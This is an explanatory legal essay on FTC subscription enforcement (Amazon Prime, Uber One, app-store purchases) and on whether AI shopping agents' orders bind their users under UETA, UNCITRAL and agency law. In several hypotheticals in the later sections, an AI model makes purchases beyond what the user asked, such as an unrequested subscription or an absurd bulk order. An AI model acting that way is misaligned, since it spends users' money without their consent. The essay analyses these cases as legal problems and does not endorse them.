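Amazon's membership program, Prime, costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year in the United States. The FTC sued Amazon over Prime in June 2023, under ROSCA and section 5, and later added three executives as defendants. The FTC alleged that customers checking out would see a large button offering free shipping and a much fainter link for refusing it. With some versions of the button, customers couldn't easily tell that they were joining Prime as well as completing the order.

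Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the cancellation process, which Amazon's employees called Iliad, after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Amazon introduced the process in 2016 and simplified it in April 2023, two months before the FTC sued.

The FTC relied heavily on Amazon's internal documents. In one, an employee wrote that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world." Another described unwanted sign-ups as "an unspoken cancer." The FTC also alleged that managers delayed or rejected clearer screens because these brought in fewer members.

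The managers' alleged reason for rejecting clearer screens is better evidence than the remarks about shadiness, because someone at a company of Amazon's size will always disapprove of something it does. If a clearer screen loses members, some of the people who joined through the unclear one probably hadn't understood it, although others may just have had second thoughts when they saw the price.

On September 17, 2025, days before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had taken billing details too early and that two of the executives would be personally liable for any violations the FTC proved. According to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), he also rejected Amazon's argument that ROSCA was too vague to enforce, both in general and in this case. The jury would decide whether customers had given express informed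 consent and whether cancelling was simple.

Amazon settled before the jury could reach a verdict. The trial began on September 22, and on September 25 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds (Ho, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*). The settlement also required Amazon to disclose Prime's terms clearly and get express informed consent. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, and *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (Smith, 2025) quotes its statement that the company and its executives "have always followed the law."

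The settlement uses a rough test of who had wanted Prime. Amazon automatically repaid people who had joined through one of the disputed screens between June 2019 and June 2025 and had used no more than three Prime benefits, according to Axios' *Amazon is sending out Amazon Prime FTC settlement refunds* (2025). Other eligible customers had until July 27, 2026 to file a claim, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Prime settlement*. Using Prime several times is decent evidence that a person knew about the membership, but weaker evidence that they had agreed to pay for it, because people may use things they haven't agreed to buy, as Burge did when he kept reading the newspaper he had asked the publisher to stop sending.

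The Amazon settlement caps refunds at $51 per person. Someone who joined Prime by accident at $14.99 a month and noticed after ten months paid about $150 and gets back about a third of it. The FTC estimated that the disputed practices affected 35 million customers, and $1.5 billion split among them would be about $43 each. If the early rounds pay out less than $1 billion, Amazon has to relax the limit on how much eligible customers can have used Prime and repay more people until the total reaches that amount, according to Fortune's *Amazon Prime settlement* (2025).

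### Small prices that led to subscriptions

JustAnswer sells online answers from lawyers, vets and other experts, advertised for as little as $1 or $5. The FTC sued the company in January 2026, alleging that customers who entered their card details to pay this fee also joined a plan costing $28 to $125 a month. The FTC again relies on ROSCA and section 5, as Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Sues JustAnswer Over Allegedly Deceptive Subscription Practices* (2026) reports. It accepts that the website gives some information about the subscription, but argues that the disclosure isn't clear and conspicuous.

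A customer with one question about a sick dog has no obvious use for a second month of answers, so it is less plausible that most silent customers wanted to continue, though some people do have many questions. PPC Land's *JustAnswer trapped consumers in hidden subscriptions* reports that many customers disputed the charges with their banks without contacting JustAnswer first, as people tend to do when they don't recognize a charge.

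The FTC also sued JustAnswer's founder and chief executive, Andrew Kurtzig. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the FTC alleges that Kurtzig rolled back clearer versions of the disclosures and reviewed internal feedback about customers' complaints. The FTC wants refunds, civil penalties and a permanent injunction. The case is pending, so no amount has been set.

Genesis Tech is closer to ordinary fraud, if the FTC's account is right. On June 2, 2026, the FTC sued 15 companies and eight people under ROSCA and the FTC Act. It alleges that they sold dozens of products, including fitness apps, PDF editors and horoscope readings, as free or available for a small one-time payment, and disclosed the recurring charge in the smallest print on the page. The defendants also allegedly charged some customers twice, added products that nobody had chosen, and kept billing people after confirming their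 cancellations. The FTC puts worldwide revenue from five of the products at nearly $250 million between early 2023 and mid-2025.

A federal court temporarily halted the business at the FTC's request. This happened much faster than in the Amazon case. Speed was necessary because the group allegedly kept registering new companies and opening new merchant accounts to avoid fraud monitoring. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

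In July 2026 the FTC brought a similar case, also pending, against Hims & Hers, which sells prescription drugs online. Customers signed up for a "free consult" and ended up with recurring charges, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Hims & Hers for Charging Consumers Without Consent* (2026). Shutterstock, which licenses photographs, settled a subscription case for $35 million in spring 2026, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Action to Halt Allegedly Deceptive Subscription Schemes* (2026) reports.

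### Vonage, Uber and the difficulty of leaving

Vonage sold internet phone service. Customers could sign up online, but the FTC alleged that they could cancel only by speaking to a "retention agent," during limited hours and through a hard-to-find phone number. Some who got through faced unexpected termination fees, and some kept paying after they cancelled. The FTC brought the case under ROSCA and section 5, and Vonage settled in November 2022 for $100 million. Less than a year later, the FTC sent nearly all of it to 389,106 customers, an average of roughly $250 each.

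The main problem at Vonage was cancellation, not sign-up, because most customers had wanted the service when they joined. Once a customer has tried to cancel and failed, another month's payment is not evidence of consent, or even silence, because the customer has already said no and the seller has ignored it.

The FTC sued Uber in April 2025 over Uber One, a plan that offers discounts on rides and deliveries for $9.99 a month or $96 a year. In December, 21 states and the District of Columbia joined an amended complaint under ROSCA, section 5 and state laws. The FTC alleges that cancelling could take as many as 23 screens and 32 actions. Uber says it doesn't charge people without their consent and that most people can now cancel in the app within 20 seconds.

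The most interesting allegations concern the deadline. Jon Tigar, the federal judge in California who is hearing the case, summarized them in his *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026). For much of the period, the app hid the "End Membership" button during the last 48 hours before the billing date. At other times it sent customers to a support department without telling them how to reach it. Some customers waited up to a day for a reply, and by then Uber had charged them again. Uber also allegedly charged customers a day or two before the stated date, including at the end of free trials.

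Suppose a customer's free trial ends on the 30th and the customer plans to cancel on the 29th. If Uber charges on the 28th, the customer pays even though the stated deadline hasn't passed. Simmons required a deadline that is obvious to the person who stays silent, so a customer who trusted the stated date didn't consent by staying silent on the 27th. The fine print mentioned the 48 hours, but Tigar noted that it gave no hour for the billing date, so customers couldn't work out exactly when the 48 hours began.

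On April 10, 2026, Tigar dismissed a claim about "$0 delivery fees" but let most of the case proceed, including the ROSCA claims. The states have to refile their claims (Tushnet, 2026, *FTC mostly succeeds in avoiding dismissal of claims against Uber*). At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence that Uber did what they allege.

In June a magistrate judge refused to give Uber more time to hand over data and said the company had been in "nonstop violation" of a court deadline (Law360, *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight*). The trial is due in February 2027 (Particle.news, *21 States and D.C. Join FTC Suit Accusing Uber*).

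Other cases about cancellation have been smaller. Arnold & Porter's *FTC and State AGs Continue To Scrutinize Subscription Practices* (2026) covers Chegg, a study-help company that paid $7.5 million, and the gym chain LA Fitness, whose case is pending. The FTC has also acted on behalf of business customers. In October 2026, it and several states sued Toast, which sells software to restaurants, over unauthorized fees, unwanted add-ons and difficult cancellation. Courts treat silence as consent more readily for merchants than for consumers, but the FTC evidently doesn't think this lets a supplier charge a restaurant for things it didn't ask for.

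### Refills at the wrong price

Lens.com sells contact lenses and offers an automatic refill plan, AutoRefill. The FTC and the attorneys general of Utah and Nevada sued the company and its owner on October 2, 2026. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, lists the legal bases as the FTC Act, ROSCA, state law and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law that also forbids getting people's financial details by deception. The plaintiffs allege that Lens.com advertised artificially low prices, used them to enroll people in AutoRefill, and did not adequately disclose how to cancel. The case is pending and has not led to any payment.

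*Lens.com*, a consumer alert from the advertising watchdog TINA.org, reports that the retailer advertised one brand at $10.19 a box, but the actual cost was $39.92 a box, even after a rebate. The advertised price required buying four boxes at $31.44 each, or $125.76, and mailing in a form for an $85 rebate. At checkout the site added $108.96 in "taxes and fees" and $9.95 for shipping, bringing the total to $244.67 before the rebate.

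TINA.org tested a single order, so its figures don't show what AutoRefill customers paid, but they do show why price matters so much in a refill plan. Contact lenses suit automatic delivery because wearers need more at fairly regular intervals, and most customers who stay silent probably do want the next box. But a customer who agreed to refills at $10 a box hasn't agreed to them at $40, and silence can't count as consent to the higher price unless the customer learns of it before the next shipment.

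### Children with their parents' cards

Between 2014 and 2017 the FTC pursued Apple, Google and Amazon over purchases inside apps. Parents let their children play games, often free ones, where the children could buy virtual coins or other items for real money, and the app store charged the parent's saved card. The FTC argued that the charges were unfair under section 5 because the account holder had not given express informed consent to them. ROSCA didn't apply, since these were single purchases with no renewal.

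Apple asked parents for a password, but according to the FTC, its screens didn't tell them that entering it would also let their child keep buying for 15 minutes without it. Some items cost $99.99, so a child who bought one every minute could spend about $1,500 on one password. One mother reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game *Tap Pet Hotel*. Apple settled in January 2014 and agreed to refund at least $32.5 million.

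Google at first required no password for purchases inside apps. In 2012 it added one, but the password prompt didn't mention the price, and entering the password allowed further purchases without it for 30 minutes. The FTC quoted employees who called the resulting complaints "friendly fraud" and "family fraud." Google settled in September 2014 for at least $19 million.

Amazon refused to settle. It launched in-app purchases in November 2011 without requiring a password, and four months later began requiring one only for single charges above $20. A child could still buy any number of $19.99 items without one. An internal email called the situation "near house on fire." In April 2016 Judge John Coughenour ruled for the FTC without a trial, which makes this the strongest precedent of the group. Amazon argued that it gave refunds freely and that parents could have used its parental controls.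 Coughenour answered that people couldn't reasonably be expected to guard against charges in an app labeled free, and that the time they spent getting refunds was itself a harm.

The judge refused the FTC's request for a lump sum of about $26.5 million and ordered Amazon to run a refund process instead. He also refused a long-term injunction, because Amazon had already changed its screens. Both sides dropped their appeals in 2017, and customers could then claim refunds on more than $70 million in charges.

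The FTC returned to saved cards in December 2022 with its case against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. Epic had saved players' card details by default, and until 2018 a child could buy the game's currency with no action by the parent. The FTC alleged that players of all ages could buy an item by accident with a single button press while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview the item. When customers disputed charges with their card companies, Epic locked their accounts, and the customers lost everything they had bought. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds under section 5 and a separate $275 million penalty for violating children's privacy law.

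The lockouts make the silence of Epic's other customers harder to interpret. A parent who noticed a $20 charge and didn't dispute it may have approved of it, or may have preferred to lose $20 rather than risk a child's whole collection of costumes.

In all four cases the account holders had agreed to something, so the FTC had to distinguish what they had agreed to from what they were paying for.

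| Company | What the account holder had done | What the FTC said this did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Typed a password for one purchase or download | Purchases during the next 15 minutes |
| Google | Let a child play; later, typed a password into a box with no price | The charge behind the box, and purchases during the next 30 minutes |
| Amazon | Kept a card on file and downloaded an app | Purchases the child made without a password |
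| Epic | Paid once, after which Epic saved the card | Later purchases by a child or by an accidental button press |

The FTC did not treat giving a company a card number or giving a child a tablet as permission to spend money, even when a parent had done both. The card number made payment possible, and the tablet let the child play. A password didn't count as permission either when the parent didn't know what it would allow.

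Apple's 15-minute window amounted to a standing permission that the parent had given without knowing it. The permission had no limit on the number or price of purchases within that time. Apple's settlement with the FTC still let it obtain consent to future charges in advance if it told the account holder what the consent covered and how long it lasted, and let the account holder withdraw it at any time. Apple also had to take reasonable steps to make sure that the person consenting was the account holder. A company designing a saved card for an AI agent could adopt those terms almost unchanged.

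The comparison between a child and an AI agent is weak in one obvious respect, because parents hadn't asked their children to shop, whereas people set up AI agents partly to do that. A user who gives an assistant a card and tells it to keep the house supplied with cat food has permitted some spending, so the dispute is about how much. The precedent is strongest where the agent buys something outside the task, or where the company's screens didn't explain what saving a card would allow. It is much weaker where the user gave a clear instruction and regrets the result.

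Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented from the Apple settlement, and his argument applies rather well to AI agents. He pointed out that complaints were a tiny fraction of purchases and that many customers liked not having to type a password every time. He thought the FTC hadn't shown that the harm to a few outweighed the convenience to the rest. Meta's executives make a similar case for letting Muse handle small tasks without asking. Wright's objection is a good argument against requiring a prompt before every purchase, but a weaker one against the settlement, which only required one clear explanation before the 15 minutes began.

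### Complaints, delays and refunds

The FTC receives about 90 complaints a day about negative options, or about 33,000 a year. It received more than 4,800 complaints about Hims & Hers over five years, according to *'They Are Thieves'* (Novak, 2026). These cover all aspects of the company, including poor medical advice, but the most common problem in the 200 complaints that the FTC released was an unwanted subscription charge and a refused refund.

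Sellers learn about problems long before the FTC does. Epic received more than a million complaints about unauthorized charges, roughly thirty times as many as the FTC now receives in a year about all negative options. If companies had to report their complaint and refund rates, the FTC could probably find the worst sellers years earlier.

Customers have waited a long time for their money.

| Case | Disputed practice began | FTC sued or settled | Refunds began | Money for customers |
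|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, in-app purchases | 2011 | January 2014 | 2014 | At least $32.5 million |
| Google, in-app purchases | 2011 | September 2014 | 2014 | At least $19 million |
| Amazon, in-app purchases | November 2011 | July 2014 | 2017 | Up to about $70 million |
| Epic Games | 2017 | December 2022 | December 2024 | $245 million |
| Amazon Prime | 2016 | June 2023 | November 2025 | $1.5 billion |

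The delay in the Prime case came despite early warnings. The privacy group EPIC and European consumer organizations had described the same screens more than four years before the settlement, according to EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025). The FTC opened its investigation in 2021, according to California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*, and took two years to sue. Customers who filed claims were still waiting in 2026 for payments due late that year, according to FOX 29's *Amazon refund settlement*.

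The sums are large by FTC standards but modest for the biggest companies. Amazon's subscription services brought in about $44 billion worldwide in 2024, so $2.5 billion is about three weeks of that revenue. *Fortnite* earned more than $9 billion in 2018 and 2019, so Epic's $245 million is also about three weeks of revenue. Vonage's $100 million was a larger share, about 7 percent of a year's revenue. These comparisons are crude because most of the revenue came from willing customers. It would be better to compare each sum with what the company earned from unwilling customers, but no public figure exists for that.

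Refunds alone are a poor deterrent whatever the company's size. Suppose a seller gains *G* from unlawful charges, faces a chance *q* of an FTC case, and would then pay *S*. The charges are profitable on average if *G* is greater than *q* × *S*. When the FTC can recover only refunds, *S* can't be larger than *G*, so the charges are profitable unless a case is certain. Civil penalties raise *S*. Amazon paid $2.5 billion in total, including $1.5 billion in refunds. If the refunds matched its gain, a seller expecting the same terms would still come out ahead whenever the chance of a case was below 60 percent. (This leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and the cost of losing the profitable screens, which may matter more than the penalty.)

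The real chance is far below 60 percent. The FTC has filed about four ROSCA cases a year since 2014, or one for roughly every 26,000 of the 106,000 businesses with negative options. Most of these businesses presumably obey the law, but even if only one in a hundred were a serious offender, four cases a year would reach one offender in 265. State attorneys general and private class actions add to the risk, but probably not enough to raise it to 60 percent.

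### What a settlement can prove

Nearly all the finished ROSCA cases ended in settlements. A settlement shows what the FTC alleged and what the company was willing to pay to end the dispute. It doesn't establish whether the allegations were true or how many customers misunderstood a screen, and no later court has to follow it.

Companies can have good reasons to settle even a case they might win. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was a little over $53,000 per violation, so 19,000 unlawful sign-ups could bring a $1 billion penalty. For 35 million customers, the theoretical maximum would be nearly $1.9 trillion. No court would impose that much, but a company can't be sure how much one would impose. *The FTC's Weak Case Against Uber One Could Cost Consumers* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy institute that opposes the suit, warns that Uber could owe billions.

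The FTC doesn't always win when a company fights. It sought almost $4 billion from the satellite broadcaster DirecTV, partly over free premium channels that later became paid. In 2018, after the FTC presented its evidence at trial, the judge rejected most of the case, and the FTC dropped the rest. The advertisements contained disclosures, and the FTC hadn't proved that the ads misled people. Some of the companies that settled might have done as well in court.

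Courts have therefore made few findings. They found that Amazon was liable for charging parents for their children's purchases and that it took Prime customers' billing details too early. No court has found that millions of people joined Prime without meaning to, though the internal documents make that allegation fairly credible.

A common objection to case-by-case enforcement is that it leaves firms unsure what the law requires. ROSCA doesn't define "simple" cancellation, and a settlement binds only the company that signs it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) sees the Hims & Hers complaint as an attempt to expand what counts as a "material term" that sellers must disclose. Davis+Gilbert concludes from the Genesis Tech complaint that phrases like "total due today" can cause trouble even when technically true, and that a full disclosure on the payment page may not make up for earlier messages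 suggesting a one-time price. A careful seller could easily get either point wrong.

The objection is fair for borderline cases, but most of the major cases were not borderline. If Uber hid the cancel button two days before a charge, the problem is clear without a definition of "simple". Large sellers also test their screens on customers, so they often know better than any regulator what people understand. JustAnswer allegedly had clearer disclosures and removed them. A small shop that bought its checkout page from a software supplier has no such test results, and it would gain the most from a written rule.

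## Whether an AI agent's commitment binds its user

The FTC's cases are about when a seller may charge a customer who never clearly agreed. If a seller sues over an unpaid order, or a user sues to get money back, the court also has to decide whether the AI agent's click counts as the user's own. One approach treats the software as a tool, so whatever it does is the user's act. The other draws on the law of human agents, so the answer depends on how much authority the user gave. The two approaches give the same result for most purchases and differ mainly on those the user didn't ask for.

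### Software as the user's tool

The main American text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters explained that the intention needed to form a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

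So the assistant and the seller's checkout could still make a contract between the cat food user and the seller, even though the user was on a plane and nobody at the seller looked at the order.

Section 9 determines whose contract it is by attributing an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters explained in a comment that a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, which they called a tool. In their example, someone programs a computer to order goods when it receives certain inventory information. If the computer sends a purchase order with that person's name on it, the order is that person's.

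The act is less decisive than this suggests, because the drafters wrote in the introduction that a machine's actions bind its user, but also that they were leaving attribution to other law. They also referred to "the person operating or programing the machine," who in the inventory example is one person or firm. With an assistant like Muse, Meta programs and runs the system, while the user may have typed only one sentence about cat food. The drafters foresaw software that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically," and left the courts to adapt the definition.

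Federal law has the same gap. Section 101(h) of the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (E-SIGN, 2000) bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." Congress gave no test for attribution, so a seller has to find one elsewhere, usually in state law.

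A 2005 United Nations convention has a similar rule for international contracts. Under Article 12, a court can't reject a contract solely because no human reviewed each step (reproduced with official notes in UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts*, 2007). The convention excludes household purchases, so it doesn't cover the cat food user, but it could help a pet shop that orders from abroad. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, also rejected the comparison between software and a human sales agent. It thought the person on whose behalf a computer was programmed should ultimately be responsible for its messages.

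### The 2024 model law and unexpected orders

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose," unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attribution. A party can't avoid attribution solely because the result was unexpected.

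The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the text lists facts that may help identify this person, including who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. The cat food user deployed the assistant and gets the food. The company that runs the assistant controls most of how it works and may earn a fee. These facts probably still point to the user, since the guide doesn't require the user to know about each operation. But if the user had never mentioned cat food, it would be hard to argue that they used the system "for that purpose."

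Article 8, which countries can leave out, gives some protection against surprises. A party can't rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

1. The party behind the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party didn't expect it.

If an assistant ordered 400 bags of cat food for a one-bedroom apartment, both of Article 8's conditions would probably be met. If it bought a single $15 subscription, the second condition would not be met, because the seller would see an ordinary order. Article 8 therefore protects people much better from absurd orders than from plausible ones they didn't want, and most unwanted subscriptions look plausible to the seller.

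### Authority by analogy

American agency law starts from the definitions in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). An agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants the act done. An agent has apparent authority when the other party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did, so an agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority.

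Suppose the owner of the whiskey bar privately tells the manager to spend no more than $500 on any order. The owner has let the manager deal with suppliers for years, and a supplier who knows nothing about the limit accepts an order for $800. The manager has no actual authority to place the order, but the supplier can probably enforce it because of the manager's apparent authority.

Software can't be an agent in this sense because it isn't a legal person and can't owe anyone loyalty. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* quotes the Restatement's commentary, which treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The commentary calls this the position "at present," and Powell argues that its drafters were thinking of programs that follow fixed rules.

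A company can be an agent, so the firm that runs the assistant might be one, as Stern and Greenwood suggest. Otherwise, a court could apply the rules on authority by analogy. The test for actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, so the court would have to adjust it, perhaps by asking what a sensible human assistant would have understood from the same instructions. Under that test, "keep the house supplied" would no longer cover cat food once the user had told the assistant that the cat had moved to a neighbor's home, even if the user had left the assistant's settings unchanged.

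Apparent authority is harder to adapt. It requires the seller to believe that someone is acting for the user, but an assistant that shops through the user's own browser, account and card gives no sign that it exists. The man who came for Robb's keyboard, for example, thought he had been writing to Robb. A court might instead use estoppel, which can make a person liable for carelessly letting others believe that a transaction was made on that person's behalf. The other party must have justifiably relied on this belief to its detriment, which is easier to show for a seller that has shipped a bag of food than for one that has only switched on a subscription. The court could also return to the objective test in *Lucy v. Zehmer* and hold the user to the order because it looked like the user's own, which would largely bring back the tool approach.

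Apparent authority makes more sense when the seller knows it is dealing with an AI agent. The seller must then persuade a court that something the user did, such as connecting an account, suggested that the agent had permission to subscribe. If the user later turns off purchases in the assistant's settings, actual authority ends, but apparent authority continues for as long as the seller can reasonably believe that nothing has changed.

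### Three versions of the cat food order

The original instruction to keep the house supplied is ambiguous, so clearer instructions make the two approaches easier to compare. In each version, the assistant joins the same $15 plan.

| What the user had asked for | Software as a tool | Authority by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| "Find a cat food plan under $20 a month and join it" | The plan binds the user | The plan binds the user through actual authority |
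| "Order one $15 bag," which the assistant misreads | The plan binds the user unless the law of mistake helps | No actual authority; the seller needs apparent authority or estoppel |
| Help with a calendar, in which the assistant notices a vet appointment | The plan probably binds the user | No actual authority, and a weak case for apparent authority |

The outcome in the second row depends on how reasonable the misreading was. If the user had written "get me the $15 cat food deal," a careful human assistant might also have joined the plan, and the user would probably have to accept the result. Actual authority thus covers some mistakes that come from reasonably misreading the instruction.

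In the third row, the seller's best argument is that the user gave the assistant a saved card and an open account. In the app-store cases, the FTC didn't treat handing over a card number as permission to spend. But those cases were about whether Apple, Google and Amazon could bill a parent for purchases made through their own app stores, whereas the cat food seller had nothing to do with how the user set up the assistant.

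When the approaches disagree, one of two people who did nothing obviously wrong takes the loss. Under the tool approach, the user pays and may try to recover the money from the company that runs the assistant. Under the authority approach, the seller loses the sale and perhaps a bag of food. A seller misled by a human agent can usually sue the agent for claiming authority that didn't exist, but with software it would have to find a claim against the company. (A user who learns about the plan and keeps it may also lose the protection of the authority approach, because a principal can adopt an unauthorized act afterwards.)

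Even if the purchase binds the user, some of its terms may not. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, describes an AI assistant that buys a replacement product whose terms turn the purchase into a subscription. Courts can refuse to enforce very unfair terms that a customer had no real chance to consider, but online customers rarely win this argument, partly because they could have read the terms before clicking. That reason is weaker when the customer never saw the checkout page. FBT Gibbons still expects courts to be reluctant to refuse enforcement, and a seller can fairly reply that the user chose to have software do the shopping.

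For a subscription, the seller also needs the user's express informed consent under ROSCA, even if the assistant made a valid contract.

### Undoing an order placed in error

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with another party's electronic agent. The standard example is a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100. The customer can avoid the order if the seller's system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if the customer:

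1. promptly tells the seller about the error and that the order was unintended;
2. takes reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroys them if the seller asks; and
3. has not used the goods or benefited from them.

Feeding the cat would therefore end the right to cancel. The seller's checkout page would usually end it too, because a confirmation screen counts as a chance to correct the error. A human may notice the extra zero on that screen, but an AI agent that misread the instruction will probably confirm the order.

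Stern and Greenwood read the section broadly. They think a customer whose assistant buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one can reverse the transaction if the assistant offered no way to prevent or correct the error. The text seems to contradict this reading, because it covers an error "made by the individual." The drafters' comment also limits the provision to human error, leaving most software mistakes to the general law of mistake.

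The user could argue that the assistant is the company's electronic agent, and that wording the request badly was an error in dealing with it. That might undo the request to the company, but it probably would not undo the separate order that the seller received. Stern and Greenwood call the implications of these rules "largely untested." Their advice to let customers review an order before it becomes final is sensible on either reading.

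Another part of section 10 could be more useful because it also covers errors by machines. Suppose the user and the seller agree that the seller will text a code to the user's phone before accepting any order over $100, but the seller skips this step. The user can avoid the order if the user followed the agreed procedure and the check would have caught the error. Few shoppers have such an agreement with a cat food company, but a shopping platform could include one in its rules.

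Anyone can invoke the general law of mistake, but it is harder to use. If only one party was mistaken, that party must show that the mistake concerned a basic assumption, that it had a material and harmful effect, and that they didn't bear the risk of it. They must also show either that the other party had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

Stern and Greenwood imagine an assistant that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. If a note with the booking mentioned the Texas conference, the French hotel might have reason to know of the mistake. The cat food seller has no such clue, and it may also argue that people who let software shop for them accept the risk of its mistakes.

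Consumers in the UK and the EU can avoid most of these arguments by using their 14-day right to cancel online purchases. They don't have to give a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the assistant followed, misread or ignored the instructions. For goods, the period normally starts on delivery. There are exceptions, such as food that spoils quickly, and the consumer may have to pay the return postage. For a $15 order, this right is probably more useful than the law of mistake, provided that the user notices the order in time. The United States has no general equivalent for online purchases.

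### Whose knowledge counts when programs make contracts

The law of mistake often depends on what the other party knew, so it is hard to apply if both parties were programs. The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading case on this problem. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program written by its director, Maxime Boonen. In April 2017, a fault cut the exchange off from outside prices, and B2C2's program sold Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, so B2C2 sued.

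Quoine argued that the traders on the other side were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 must have known. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. The majority therefore looked at Boonen's state of mind, because a program of this kind does only what its programmer set it to do. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the program's offer, and whether he had tried to take advantage of the mistake. It considered what he knew from the time of programming until the contract was made.

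Boonen had set an extreme price for times when the program lacked market data, but the court didn't find that he had the necessary knowledge. It also thought the traders' mistake was about how the platform worked, not about the terms of the contract, as Asia Law Network notes. Four of the five judges upheld the ruling that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The fifth, Jonathan Mance, would have let the reversal stand, reasoning that any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong.

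The majority's reasoning depends on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. An assistant built on a language model doesn't work this way. Neither its engineers nor its user considered the cat food plan, so a court looking for the person who had thought about the purchase might not find one. The court in *Quoine* left open how to treat this type of system, which is the subject of *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*.

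*Quoine* may be more useful for judging sellers, whose checkout pages are still mostly conventional programs. Suppose a seller designs a page that AI agents regularly misread, and knows that nobody who understood the offer would accept it. The seller's knowledge would count from the day it designed the page, even if no employee ever saw an order. The test is demanding, though, because it fails if one customer in ten understands the offer and still wants the product.

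### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the reduced fare after booking. Moffatt bought a ticket and later learned from the airline's employees that the chatbot was wrong. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in February 2024 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

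Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions (Law360, *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*). The tribunal rejected this argument. It held that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

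The tribunal made Air Canada pay for careless information from its chatbot, and this liability didn't depend on whether the chatbot had changed the terms of the ticket. It didn't decide that a chatbot can bind a company to a contract, though people often cite the case as proof of that. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract but never produced the relevant part. In Daly's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), an email exchange among law academics, Steve Hedley pointed out that this was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Other courts don't have to follow it.

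The result is still hard to dispute, and it fits the tool approach. But Air Canada chose the chatbot, put it on its own website and could have corrected its answers. A consumer who uses Muse or a dot can choose some settings but can't inspect or repair the model. The case for holding a company responsible for its software is therefore stronger than the case for holding a consumer responsible for a company's software. The cat food user's position is closer to Moffatt's than to the airline's, and it would be odd to cite *Moffatt* against that user without saying so.

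### Who should bear the loss

UNCITRAL's 2007 notes clearly state the principle of strict attribution, the view that the person for whom software acts should be responsible for whatever it does. The user chose to use the software, and the seller can't see the user's instructions to it. If sellers had to worry about hidden limits, they might refuse orders from AI agents or demand proof of authority even for small purchases. The objection is that the user may have had no practical way to prevent the error. UNCITRAL acknowledged that the principle might need softening when a system produces messages that nobody could reasonably have expected, and that responsibility may depend on how much control the person had over the software.

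Powell argues that the law should recognize autonomous systems as persons for the purposes of agency law, so that its ordinary rules could apply directly. The user would then generally not have to pay for an order outside the agent's actual or apparent authority. But recognizing software as a person doesn't give it any money, so a seller who can't recover from the user couldn't recover from the agent either.

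Kolt (2026) also analyzes AI agents through agency law but doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents will be enough. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on systems that make, at great speed and scale, decisions people can't interpret. Software can easily check a spending limit, but it is much harder to check whether a monthly plan falls within an instruction to "keep the house supplied", and a user who has to monitor every such decision gains little from delegating it.

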